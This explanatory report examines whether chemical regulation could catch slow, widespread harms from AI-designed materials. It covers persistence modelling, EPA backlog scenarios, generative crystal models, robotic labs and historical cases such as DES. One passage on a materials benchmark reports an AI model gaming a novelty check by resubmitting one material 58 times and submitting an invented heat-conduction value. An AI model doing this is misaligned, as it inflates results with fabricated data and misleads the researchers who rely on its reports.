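# Catching delayed and diffuse harms from AI-discovered materials and chemicals

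## How a new substance can do harm years later or far away

Governments use chemical regulation, a set of laws and official checks, to decide which substances companies may sell and on what conditions. A substance is any chemical or material on the market, such as a solvent, dye, polymer, crystal or nanomaterial. Global inventories list about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures. Outside the data that regulators require, the scientific literature has environmental measurements for fewer than 20,000 of them (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2026, *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation*). Some useful products have done serious, unintended harm that people often recognised only after decades.

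Harm from a new substance can escape notice because it is delayed or diffuse. Delayed harm appears years or decades after people first use or come into contact with the substance. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people, species or places that nobody can trace any single case to its cause.

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose new chemicals and materials, and help make them in some laboratories. If AI greatly increases the number of new substances, what system of regulation could cope, and would that system catch slow damage to the environment?

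### From the laboratory to the river

In an invented example, a paint company wants a façade paint that sheds rain and keeps its colour for twenty years. Its chemists design a new additive that repels water and that sunlight and microbes can hardly break down. This durability helps sell the paint, but it also means that any additive that reaches a river will have high persistence, which is the length of time a substance lasts in the environment before it breaks down.

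Regulators seldom take part in design, but they can tell chemists in advance which traits will bring closer scrutiny. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Category for Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic New Chemical Substances* (1999) set out how the agency would treat new substances that persist, build up in living things and are toxic. When commenters on the draft pointed out that pigments are designed to persist, EPA replied that persistence alone would not put a substance in the category.

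Before selling the additive, the company must go through premarket review, which means either passing an official check or giving notice. In the United States, it must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing or importing the additive. EPA can then prohibit the additive, limit its production, use or disposal, or require tests. If EPA refuses the additive, there is nothing to clean up, because the paint is not yet on any walls.

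People first come into contact with the additive during manufacture, when workers handle it and the plant discharges traces of it in waste water. At this stage, a regulator can set limits at a handful of known sites. Once painters have spread the additive over thousands of buildings, the regulator has to set conditions on the product instead, such as a maximum concentration or a list of permitted uses. A ban at that point would stop new sales, but rain would keep washing the additive off walls that had already been painted.

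Rain washes some of the additive off. Real façade coatings lose chemicals this way, and in laboratory experiments described by the trade publication edie, the leaching was worst in the first rain after painting. For *Emissions from Building Materials*, researchers sampled runoff from roofs, façades and storm sewers in two residential districts of Berlin over a year and a half. In the storm sewer, concentrations of diuron and terbutryn, two biocides in façade coatings, exceeded the limits for surface waters. Rivers dilute the sewer water, so they may still meet those limits, but the biocides clearly have a route from walls to rivers.

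The Berlin team also found transformation products, substances that form when the original one reacts or breaks down after release. A laboratory testing only for the original molecule would miss them. Authorities can treat stormwater or restrict discharges at this stage, but the pollution now comes from every painted wall in the district.

### How a small release builds up

Scientists usually express persistence as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a given quantity to break down. Suppose that walls across a region release the additive into a lake at a steady rate of one tonne a year, and that only breakdown removes it. The quantity in the lake then rises towards a limit equal to the yearly release times the half-life in years, divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

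| Half-life | Eventual load in the lake | Share of that load present after one year | Time for the load to fall to 1% once releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.24 tonnes | 98% | 13 months |
| 6 months | 0.72 tonnes | 75% | 3.3 years |
| 10 years | 14.4 tonnes | 7% | 66 years |

An assessor who considers one year of releases sees nearly all of the eventual load for the two-month substance, but about a fifteenth of it for the ten-year substance.

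EPA had this difficulty with alkylated diphenyls, a group of industrial chemicals that a company submitted for review in 1990. The available data suggested half-lives in water well below six months, though not necessarily below two months. EPA expected the chemicals to reach rivers and limited their use to sites that could keep the concentration in the water at or below 1 microgram per litre. It also told the company that there might be a long-term risk it could not quantify, because its assessments typically covered only one year of releases. In 1998, monitoring detected the chemicals in fish fillets and in sediment from the stream that received the discharge.

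That result showed that the chemical was present, but EPA reported no injury to fish or people. EPA's screening assumption that a chemical's half-life in sediment is four times its half-life in water suggests why a one-year view was too short. A chemical with a half-life of four months in water would have a half-life of sixteen months in sediment, and after a year it would have reached only about 40% of its eventual load there. EPA used the case to defend a cut-off of two months for closer review, while international agreements on known long-lived pollutants had widely settled on six.

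Animals can build up far higher concentrations of a substance than the water around them contains, a process called bioaccumulation. One common measure of it, the bioconcentration factor, is the concentration in a fish divided by the concentration in its water. EPA's closer review begins at a factor of 1,000. At that factor, fish living in water with 1 microgram of a substance per litre would contain 1 milligram per kilogram. Chemists can estimate the factor before testing any fish from how the substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for fat.

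A substance must persist to some degree to bioaccumulate, or build up in an animal's body, but not every persistent substance does, because the animal may not absorb it or may break it down. Certain surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents, are persistent and toxic but accumulate very little. A substance can also persist and accumulate without being toxic, as calcium does.

A long-lived substance can also travel far before it breaks down. EPA infers that dioxins and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals) reach remote regions mainly through the air. If the additive did the same, it could reach countries whose regulators never reviewed the paint.

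### Hazard, exposure and risk

A substance can be present in a lake without doing harm. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) uses a zoo tiger to explain the difference between hazard and risk in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A hazard is the potential to do harm, which a tiger has whether or not it is caged. Exposure is contact with the hazard, including the amount and route of contact. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm, so a caged tiger is a large hazard but a small risk. Assessors identify the hazard, describe its effects, estimate exposure and then combine these to judge the risk.

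*Exposure Pathway*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists five parts to trace when deciding whether anyone near a polluted site has been in contact with a chemical: a source, movement or change in the environment, a place of contact, a way into the body, and the people exposed. Removing any one part stops the exposure. A family on mains water, for example, takes in nothing from a contaminated well that it does not use. The paint additive might wash off a wall into a sewer, flow into a lake, and build up in fish that people eat. A regulator could still prevent that exposure at a late stage by advising people not to eat the fish, but this would not protect the lake.

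Latency is the interval between exposure and the first visible effect. It is separate from persistence, since a substance can vanish from the environment in a week and still cause a disease twenty years later. Latency can also add to the time a substance takes to build up. If the additive took fifteen years to reach a harmful level in fish, and the illness it caused took another twenty to show, the first patients would appear thirty-five years after the paint was first used.

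By then the only official check that can still find the problem is post-market monitoring, which measures a substance and its effects after it is in use. Monitoring can reveal harms that premarket review missed, but only if somebody measures the right substance in the right place.

Either check can produce a false negative, where the assessor judges a harmful substance safe and people or wildlife suffer the damage. It can also produce a false positive, where the assessor judges a safe substance harmful and people lose a useful product. Coria and colleagues point out that false negatives can arise when existing methods cannot detect a substance's effects.

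EPA catches more dangerous substances with a two-month half-life cut-off than with a six-month one, but it also flags more harmless ones. The agency acknowledged that there was no scientific "bright line" and called the choice a policy decision. It also rejected some commenters' request to ban every substance above the lower cut-offs until tests were complete, because too much about a new substance is uncertain at that stage.

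The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2023) argued that every persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substance should get a full review, since even small releases can create long-term risks. Its examples included the insecticide DDT, which affected whole ecosystems such as the Great Lakes. Since January 2025, EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) has barred companies from using the low-volume and low-release exemptions from full review for certain substances of this kind, and for any PFAS, a family of thousands of highly persistent fluorinated chemicals.

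### Delayed, diffuse or both

Harms are often both delayed and diffuse, but they can be only one of these. The harm from asbestos in factories was delayed but not diffuse. Workers fell ill years after breathing the dust, but they belonged to known workforces, so doctors could compare their illness with their exposure.

Façade biocides cause harm that is diffuse rather than delayed. They stop algae from growing on walls and do the same in streams, where they arrive from countless buildings at once. In a river study reported by edie, researchers concluded that some of the pollutants had not come from farms, because the compounds had no agricultural use or because their levels did not follow the farming seasons. Such evidence can rule out farms as a source, but it cannot identify which building a chemical came from.

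Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants and aerosol gases, damaged the ozone layer, a harm that was both delayed and diffuse. They are among the cases in the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024).

A regulator needs good records and patience to catch delayed harm in a known group, and samples from many places to catch diffuse harm that comes quickly. When harm is both delayed and diffuse, somebody has to sample widely for decades, usually before anyone has shown a reason to.

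### The main laws

Four bodies of law recur in what follows.

- The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which Congress amended in 2016, covers industrial and commercial chemicals from manufacture to disposal and directs EPA to look for "unreasonable risks", as Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.
- The EU's REACH regulation of 2006, on registering, evaluating, authorising and restricting chemicals, covers in principle all substances, including those in paints, clothing and furniture, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The REACH Regulation*.
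- Pesticide law covers products that companies sell to kill, repel or control pests.
- Medicines law covers products that companies sell to prevent, diagnose or treat disease.

In the United States, the intended use decides which law applies, so one substance can fall under several. For example, EPA has examined the use of bisphenol A in making plastics and resins under TSCA, but the act does not cover its use in materials that touch food, according to J. J. Keller's *Covered and excluded substances*. The invented additive would come under TSCA as an ordinary paint ingredient, but if the company sold it as an algae killer, pesticide law would apply instead. In the EU, the company would have to register the additive under REACH once it made or imported 1 tonne or more a year, a threshold given by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

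Neither TSCA nor REACH seems likely to change much soon. Congress may renew the fees companies pay under TSCA before its current session ends, but Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks larger changes to the act are unlikely in that time. In Europe, *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported in August that no major changes to REACH were likely in the near future.

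### What AI might change

AI might raise the number of new substances by making it much easier to search for candidates. Generative models propose structures with the properties a designer asks for, and other models sort the results before any laboratory work begins. MatterGen and GNoME, two systems for finding new crystals, work through millions of structures, according to *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Myers and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) describes how laboratories that join such models to robots could run day and night with little human input. A candidate still has to be synthesized, produced at scale and sold before it can pollute anything.

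The models' search criteria matter as much as their speed. Mannan and colleagues found that the systems select for structural stability and useful properties, and don't include environmental constraints in their goals, their training data or how they sort candidates. Structural stability here means that a crystal holds together, which is different from persistence in a river. Drug developers, by contrast, consider toxicity at every stage from the first molecule to approval.

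AI might also improve structure-based prediction, which uses statistical or AI models to estimate a substance's toxicity or persistence from its molecular structure. EPA already used simpler computer estimates in the 1990s when it had no test data, and leaned towards a "reasonable worst case". GAO reports that researchers are now developing AI tools that learn from data on existing chemicals to predict the toxicity of new ones, and that companies have used AI to screen candidates and help design safer substitutes. Coria and colleagues suggest that predictions could direct scarce public money for independent tests towards the chemicals most likely to pose risks.

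Designers could use such forecasts even earlier. Mannan and colleagues propose building life cycle assessment, the accounting of a material's environmental effects from raw material to waste, into the search for new materials. As they chose a molecule for their additive, the paint company's chemists would then see an estimate of what it does after it leaves the wall.

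## How many new substances AI is likely to bring to market

AI models have proposed millions of new materials, but laboratories have made very few of them, and US regulators receive fewer submissions for new chemicals than they did in 2017. The number of new substances reaching the market could plausibly double within a decade or so, but a hundredfold rise would require much more than better ways of finding candidates.

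### How models propose new structures

A generative model learns patterns from a database of known structures and uses them to produce new ones. *Beyond Structure* (Lambard, 2026) describes several kinds. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to known structures until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then turn fresh noise into a new structure. An autoregressive model builds a structure one atom or fragment at a time, predicting each from the ones already placed.

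The best-known list of predicted crystals came from GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It used models to propose candidates and physics calculations to check them. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 as stable, according to *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*. GNoME's developers compared this to nearly 800 years of accumulated human knowledge. However, stability was calculated, and such calculations often favour structures that no laboratory can make.

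Many generated crystals also closely resemble known ones. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, took 10,000 crystals from each of five models and discarded any that broke basic chemical rules or were too unstable. They first checked the rest for exact duplicates in the training data. If a crystal had none, they took similar known crystals, swapped in its elements and used a computer model to adjust the atoms' positions, to see if this reproduced the generated crystal. Depending on the model, 81% to 92% of the generated crystals were duplicates or swaps. For MatterGen, about 21% were duplicates and 61% were swaps.

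Among known crystals that the models had not trained on, a similar share, 94%, were duplicates or swaps. Chemists have long found new compounds by replacing one element with another, so the models were largely repeating an old and successful method. A swap can also matter to a regulator, because a crystal with aluminium in place of gallium has a different formula and may have a different toxicity, even if its atoms are arranged in a familiar pattern. Only the duplicates, between 8% and 30% of each model's output, would clearly add nothing to a chemical inventory.

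### Making the structures

In a robotic laboratory, software chooses ingredients and conditions, machines mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments analyse the product. The software uses the result to plan the next experiment. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best of these laboratories "fenced-in explorers", because they work quickly and reliably only within a well-defined range of experiments. Sticky powders and viscous liquids are still difficult for the robots to handle.

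It can also be hard to tell what a robot has made. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu, Stiles and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that the automated reading of X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. Elements that a computer places at separate positions often share positions in a real crystal, so the crystal may be a compound chemists already know. Coley cites the dispute as evidence that understanding ambiguous results is a challenge of its own.

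In a later paper, *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick out structures that a laboratory could probably make. They applied it to three databases, including GNoME's, and tried to make some of the candidates in a furnace.

| Step | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Computed structures in the databases | 4.4 million |
| Judged possible to make | 1.3 million |
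| Highest scores, without platinum-group metals | about 15,000 |
| Oxides only, with toxic compounds removed | about 500 |
| Probably new and chemically realistic | 80 |
| Attempted | 24 |
| Recovered and analysed | 16 |
| Target structure made | 7 |
| New or previously unreported | 2 |

The large early drops show how selective the team was, since nobody tried to make the structures it left out. Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Counting those eight, the team succeeded in seven of 24 attempts (29%), with candidates chosen because they looked easy to make. The experiments took three days, a pace at which the team could have tried all 80 targets in ten days, so the supply of good targets may limit this work more than furnace time does.

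Lambard reports that, across a wider range of searches, laboratories have made fewer than 2% of more than 50,000 predicted low-energy structures. Chemists have not attempted most of them, so this is not a failure rate either. But he lists many obstacles to making them. There may be no known reaction that leads to the structure, the ingredients may be unstable or expensive, or a different compound may form first.

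General-purpose AI models have been particularly poor at writing recipes for making new materials. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test that the company Discovered Materials published in August 2026, seven models searched for insulating materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. Together they found more than 500 new candidates that met the targets in calculations, but only one had a plausible recipe, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI grader using experts' criteria judged 81% of that model's recipes critically flawed, and 96% of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

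The same test showed that a count of discoveries can easily mislead. In an early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by repeating its basic unit to build larger versions, which the novelty check treated as new. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented value for heat conduction. Newer models may do better, but regulators should not use a list of AI discoveries to forecast their workload.

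### Molecules may come faster than crystals

Chemists have better tools for planning the synthesis of carbon-based molecules than of crystals, and AI is now helping to expand the range of reactions they can use. In 2026 the company Molecule.one connected Google's Gemini 4 to Maria, its own chemistry AI, which directs a robotic laboratory. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the two systems took 31 days to devise and confirm a new way to join amines and aldehydes, both common ingredients, into drug-like molecules.

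According to the Russian-language report *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, the work began on 2 October and the systems proposed the reaction three days later. By 12 October they had a plan for 384 experiments, which took 30 minutes to draw up. Chemists then checked and corrected the plan, and the first experiments did not give the expected result. Сизов (2026) writes in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* that the project would have failed without people, although it saved them much of the labour.

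A new reaction can add many more substances than a new crystal can, because chemists can vary the reaction's ingredients. A reaction that joined any of 100 amines to any of 100 aldehydes would give 10,000 products. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the molecules from the new process do not appear in two large commercial catalogues. The laboratory can run 12,000 experiments a week, according to Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships*, though each uses only microlitres of liquid.

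### Finding a use, scaling up and selling

A substance that a laboratory has made may still be useless. Coley notes that AI-designed molecules with the highest predicted scores often underperform once chemists make them. Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in late 2026 he had seen no major AI breakthrough in materials discovery after five or six years of intense activity, 詹 reports. That is one expert's judgement, but it is consistent with the small number of confirmed new materials in the experiments above.

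The next step is scale-up, where a recipe that works for milligrams may fail for tonnes. A new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to engineering use, according to Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society. In 2011 the United States launched a programme to cut that time by more than half, and China later set a similar goal, but neither effort has halved development times generally. Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University thinks an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take between six months and three years. Products from GNoME's 2023 list would arrive between 2033 and 2043 on the older timetable, but some could already be on sale on Snyder's.

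A company that notifies a regulator of a new substance may still never produce it. US companies must tell EPA when they start making or importing a substance that has been through full review. From June 2016 to 1 November 2025, EPA received 2,803 notices for full review and 1,482 notices that production or import had begun, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The second count is about half the first, though the two don't cover exactly the same substances, because some were still under review and others had entered it before June 2016.

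Official counts cannot show how many of these substances came from AI, because EPA sorts its figures by type of submission and not by how a company found the substance. Fragrance is one area to watch. Molecule.one describes its case study with Osmo, a fragrance company, as the first use of AI-driven synthesis of small molecules outside the drug industry. Perfumers use small amounts of each ingredient, so a company might bring a new one to market without building a large plant. Small amounts of the ingredient would then enter wastewater from many homes.

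### How many new substances regulators see now

The latest yearly counts measure different things.

| Place | Yearly count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 404 (fiscal 2025) | 175 notices for full review and 229 requests for exemptions |
| EU | about 3,800 (average, 2021–2025) | Companies' first registrations, including those for older substances |
| UK | about 23 (average, 2021–2025) | Registrations of novel substances |
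| China | about 220 (2025, rough estimate) | New substances approved at 1 tonne or more a year |

The EU figure comes from CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, which summarises a report by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The figure looks large because several companies may register the same substance. The UK runs its own version of REACH and counts novel substances separately. The Health and Safety Executive's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports 116 registrations over five years, 83 of them for 1 to 10 tonnes a year.

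The estimate for China extrapolates from the sizes of two batches of approvals. Freyr Solutions' *China MEE Discloses Approval Results of 10th Batch* reports that the environment ministry's tenth batch for larger volumes in 2025 held seven substances. Freyr Solutions also reports that the ministry had reached its 17th batch for smaller volumes by 12 December. An earlier smaller-volume batch held nine substances. If those two batch sizes were typical, the total would be 10 × 7 plus 17 × 9, or 223 substances.

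Many AI-designed crystals might never appear in the Chinese count. *Progress in Environmental Management Policy on Chemicals in China* (Du, 2025) lists materials and alloys among the categories that the registration rules do not cover. A surge would also be slow to appear in China's public inventory, because substances registered at 10 tonnes or more join it five years after their first registration. The ministry added 44 substances to the inventory in spring 2025.

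The US and Chinese counts add up to about 620 a year, or less than 0.2% of the roughly 350,000 chemicals and mixtures in the world's inventories. The US figures also show no sign of an AI surge. Submissions fell from 864 in fiscal 2017 to 404 in fiscal 2025, the lowest full-year total since the 2016 amendments to TSCA. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, links the early part of the fall to uncertainty about review times. If companies are holding back substances for that reason, faster reviews could increase submissions even without AI.

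### If submissions rose 2, 10 or 100 times

EPA closed 396 cases in fiscal 2025, almost as many as it received, but 583 were still pending on 1 November 2025. The table below shows what would happen if submissions rose and EPA kept closing cases at its 2025 pace.

| Submissions compared with 2025 | Received each year | Added to the backlog each year | Time needed to review one year's submissions |
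|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 404 | 8 | 1 year |
| 2 times | 808 | 412 | 2 years |
| 10 times | 4,040 | 3,644 | 10 years |
| 100 times | 40,400 | 40,004 | 102 years |

EPA has handled twice the current number of submissions before. It regularly received more than 1,000 a year before the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act, and it closed 1,040 cases in fiscal 2017. Before the amendments, however, it dropped about 80% of new chemicals from further review and let them go to market. It must now decide on the risk of every substance submitted for full review, and EPA estimates that this requirement multiplied its workload by about five.

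EPA has little spare capacity. GAO found that the agency met the 90-day limit in fewer than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, and EPA mainly blamed a lack of staff and other resources. Its chemicals office was under a freeze on outside hiring in September 2025, according to Inside EPA's *A Long-Term Hiring Freeze Could Add To New Chemicals Division Problems* (2025). By mid-2026 the agency had slightly reduced its backlog, but Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* warned that EPA could lose both fees and funding.

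If submissions rose tenfold, EPA would need about ten times the staff, or would have to do a tenth of the work on each review. If they rose a hundredfold, it could review about one substance in a hundred at its present pace, and would receive as many submissions in 16 months as it did from the start of the programme to June 2016. In the UK, HSE checked companies' data for 51 of the 116 novel registrations in five years, or 44%. The same number of checks would cover 22% if registrations doubled, 4% if they rose tenfold and less than half of 1% if they rose a hundredfold.

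Robots would help more with making substances than with testing them for slow harm. A laboratory that ran 12,000 experiments a week could, in a year, run about 15 on each of the 40,400 substances in the largest scenario. But microlitre samples are too small for many safety tests, and a test for a half-life of several months has to run for much of that time. Robots cannot make a substance break down sooner, though they can run more of these tests at once if somebody pays for the space and equipment.

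To double US submissions with crystals alone, companies would have to submit about 0.1% of the 380,000 stable crystals on GNoME's list each year. A tenfold rise would take about 1% a year, and a hundredfold rise more than 10%. Laboratories have made fewer than 2% of the predicted structures that Lambard counts, so crystals alone are very unlikely to produce a hundredfold rise with today's methods. New molecules and polymers could more easily produce a tenfold rise, if AI also made scale-up much cheaper. For a hundredfold rise, companies would also need buyers for tens of thousands of new products every year.

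### Does designing for durability create persistent pollution?

How much the number of new substances matters depends on whether they replace worse ones and whether AI favours traits that make pollution last. Critics of AI-led design can point to the hypothetical paint additive, which persisted in the river because its chemists had designed it to last on walls. An AI system that searched millions of molecules for similar durability might find even more persistent ones.

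A larger search lets chemists select more strictly for durability, which can also make the chosen substances more persistent in the environment, even if nobody wants that. Suppose that durability in use and persistence in the environment have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and that both follow a bell curve. If chemists chose from the most durable tenth of candidates, a typical choice would be more persistent than about 81% of all candidates. If AI let them choose from the most durable ten-thousandth, a typical choice would be more persistent than about 98%.

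The success criteria that Discovered Materials lists cover heat conduction, electrical properties, strength and stability, but not toxicity or breakdown after disposal, so a material could meet them and still be toxic or persist in the environment. Demand may also favor stable materials. Jürgen Caro of the University of Hannover says that chemists already have more than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals with metal and carbon-based parts. He thinks keeping existing ones stable in damp and impure conditions is more important than finding another 100,000.

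The link between durability and lasting pollution is weaker for some products. Metal atoms do not break down, so a lead compound leaves lead behind even if its crystal is fragile, and a more stable crystal may release the lead more slowly. Durability can also reduce pollution at its source. An additive that stays in the paint does not reach the river, and a façade with longer-lasting paint needs fewer coats. The greatest concern is therefore a durable carbon-based molecule that escapes from the product during normal use.

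AI could also search for molecules that last in the product but break down after release. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is durable enough for the paint, and that one in 100 of those breaks down quickly in a river. Chemists who screened 1,000 candidates would probably find none that did both, while those who screened a million would find about ten. Prein and colleagues removed toxic compounds before they made anything, which shows that designers can add a safety filter early. A filter for persistence would work only if the predictions were good enough, and screening a million candidates also creates more opportunities for a persistent molecule to be misclassified as safe.

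The argument for safer replacements therefore depends on what designers ask for, and many don't ask for rapid breakdown. It also depends on how quickly regulators clear the replacements. On 28 May 2026, 307 of the 453 new chemicals under review at EPA had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council. While a safer substitute waits for review, the more harmful chemical it would replace can stay on sale.

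## Why slow and widely spread harms escape ordinary tests

Faster reviews would protect people and wildlife only if the tests could detect the harm. In an ordinary safety test, a laboratory exposes a few animal species to known doses for a limited time and checks for a set list of effects. A substance can pass and still do damage if its concentration keeps rising for decades, if illness appears long after exposure, if it only slightly raises the rate of a common disease, or if it harms an untested species.

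### How a persistent substance accumulates

Suppose that companies release a substance at a constant rate E, and that a constant fraction k of the amount in the environment breaks down each year. If S is the stock, meaning the amount present, then its rate of change is release minus breakdown:

dS/dt = E − kS

The stock stops growing when breakdown equals release, which happens at S = E/k. The gap between the stock and this final level starts at E/k, because the stock starts at zero, and it shrinks by the fraction k each year. After t years the gap is therefore (E/k)e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718. Subtracting the gap from the final level gives the stock:

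S(t) = (E/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The breakdown rate k is 0.693 divided by the half-life. The eventual loads in the earlier lake example come from the same equation. The table below compares two substances that companies release at 100 tonnes a year.

| | Half-life of 20 days | Half-life of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after 1 year | 8 tonnes | 98 tonnes |
| Stock after 10 years | 8 tonnes | 845 tonnes |
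| Final stock | 8 tonnes | about 2,900 tonnes |
| Time to reach 90% of the final stock | 66 days | 66 years |
| Time after a ban until a tenth is left | 66 days | 66 years |

Suppose the long-lived substance starts to do harm once 1,500 tonnes have built up, which takes about 21 years. If scientists and regulators then need ten years to find the cause and ban the substance, the stock will have reached about 1,900 tonnes. It will stay above the harmful level for seven years after the ban. A ban on the short-lived substance would halve its stock in 20 days.

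Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, found the same pattern in a model of the world's lower atmosphere, surface ocean and topsoil. They released four hypothetical chemicals into the air at the same constant rate. The two with half-lives of 2 days levelled off after 20 days, while the two with half-lives of 2,000 days took 33 and 48.5 years to do so.

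One of the long-lived chemicals had a half-life 1,000 times as long as its short-lived counterpart's, but after ten years its concentration in soil was 84,000 times as high. It lasted long enough to fall out of the air and build up in the ground.

In a second run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The concentration of the long-lived chemical kept rising until year 14.5, because emissions, though falling, still exceeded losses until then. The model may understate the problem, since it counts a chemical as lost once it moves into the deep ocean, deep soil or stratosphere. With constant emissions, these moves made up 40% to 47% of the long-lived chemicals' eventual losses.

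### Is persistence alone enough reason to regulate?

Cousins and colleagues argue that high persistence alone is enough reason to regulate a chemical, and call this the "P-sufficient" approach. Nobody can list every effect a chemical might have, so testers will always miss some. A ban soon ends exposure to a short-lived chemical, but the concentration of a highly persistent one may have risen for decades before anyone discovers that it is harmful, and people can clean up only the worst sites, not the oceans. Cousins and colleagues therefore propose treating high persistence as a stand-in for harms that nobody has found yet.

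In 2019 they knew of no country that regulated substances for persistence alone. Under REACH, for example, a company had to minimise emissions of a substance that was both very persistent and very bioaccumulative, but not of one that was only very persistent. They suggested phasing out non-essential uses first, while keeping uses that protect health or safety and have no workable alternative. They gave a half-life of six months as a sign of high persistence, but left the legal cut-off to be set later.

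One objection is that acting on persistence is too cautious. Cousins and colleagues reply that it is prevention and not just precaution, because many of the known highly persistent chemicals have done serious damage. But their main examples are CFCs, PCBs and PFAS, which scientists studied closely because they caused trouble. Nobody has a comparable record of persistent chemicals that did no harm, so we cannot tell from these cases how often persistence leads to damage.

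Cousins and colleagues write that concentrations of a persistent chemical will pass certain harmful thresholds if releases continue. The equation shows that this is true only if the final stock, E/k, is large enough. At a release of 1 kilogram a year, a substance with a 20-year half-life would never exceed 29 kilograms. For a half-life of 1,000 years, however, the existence of a limit gives little reassurance. At 100 tonnes a year, the stock would approach 144,000 tonnes and take 3,300 years to get 90% of the way there.

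Arp, Aurich and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring*, call "the dose makes the poison" an irresponsible rule for managing persistent substances that accumulate. The maxim is true, but the dose a regulator considers at approval may be far below the dose people receive fifty years later. Arp and colleagues also show that a single half-life can mislead, because some plastics known as oxo-polymers break down completely in farm soil but can persist if they reach the sea.

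The case for acting on persistence alone is therefore strongest for very long-lived substances that companies release widely, and it supports limits on release better than a general ban. Cousins and colleagues intend this approach to add to ordinary risk assessment. It would do little against the drugs and the tyre additive described below, which caused harm without building up for decades.

### A cancer in the next generation

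From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. The drug soon left the mothers' bodies. Years later, some of their daughters developed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix that doctors had rarely seen in young women.

Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already tested DES in a large controlled trial, and reported in 1953 that it prevented no more miscarriages than a placebo did. Just over 800 women in the trial took DES, so they probably had about 400 daughters. Later studies put the risk of the cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter into her thirties, they could have expected only 0.4 cases and would have had a two-in-three chance of finding none.

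Doctors also had little reason to look, because many people believed that toxic chemicals did not cross the placenta, according to *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms* (Bowles, 2022). The same belief slowed the recognition of mercury poisoning in babies in Minamata, Japan.

The discovery began with eight patients in Boston, all born between 1946 and 1951. For *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer matched each patient with four other young women born in the same hospital within a few days of her, and interviewed all the mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES early in pregnancy, but none of the other 32 mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women would be among the eight patients would be about 1 in 2.3 million.

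The troubled pregnancies themselves might instead have caused the cancer, because the patients' mothers had also had more bleeding and more previous miscarriages, which were the reasons doctors prescribed DES. But Greenwald and colleagues soon found five more patients in New York State's cancer registry, and all five mothers had taken synthetic oestrogens. In November 1971 the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. By then, as many as 10 million American mothers and children had been exposed.

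Researchers could find the cause because the cancer was so rare. Eight cases in one city were surprising enough to need explaining, and almost nothing else was known to cause the disease in women so young. Mothers could also remember taking a prescribed drug, or their doctors could look it up, whereas few people know which chemicals were in their drinking water twenty years ago.

DES also raised the risk of more common problems, which took much longer to establish. In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, Hoover and colleagues (2011) compared 4,653 exposed daughters with 1,927 unexposed women. They estimated that 3.9% of the exposed women developed breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 55, compared with 2.2% of the unexposed women. That is 17 more cases per 1,000 women, far more than the 1 in 1,000 who developed the rare cancer.

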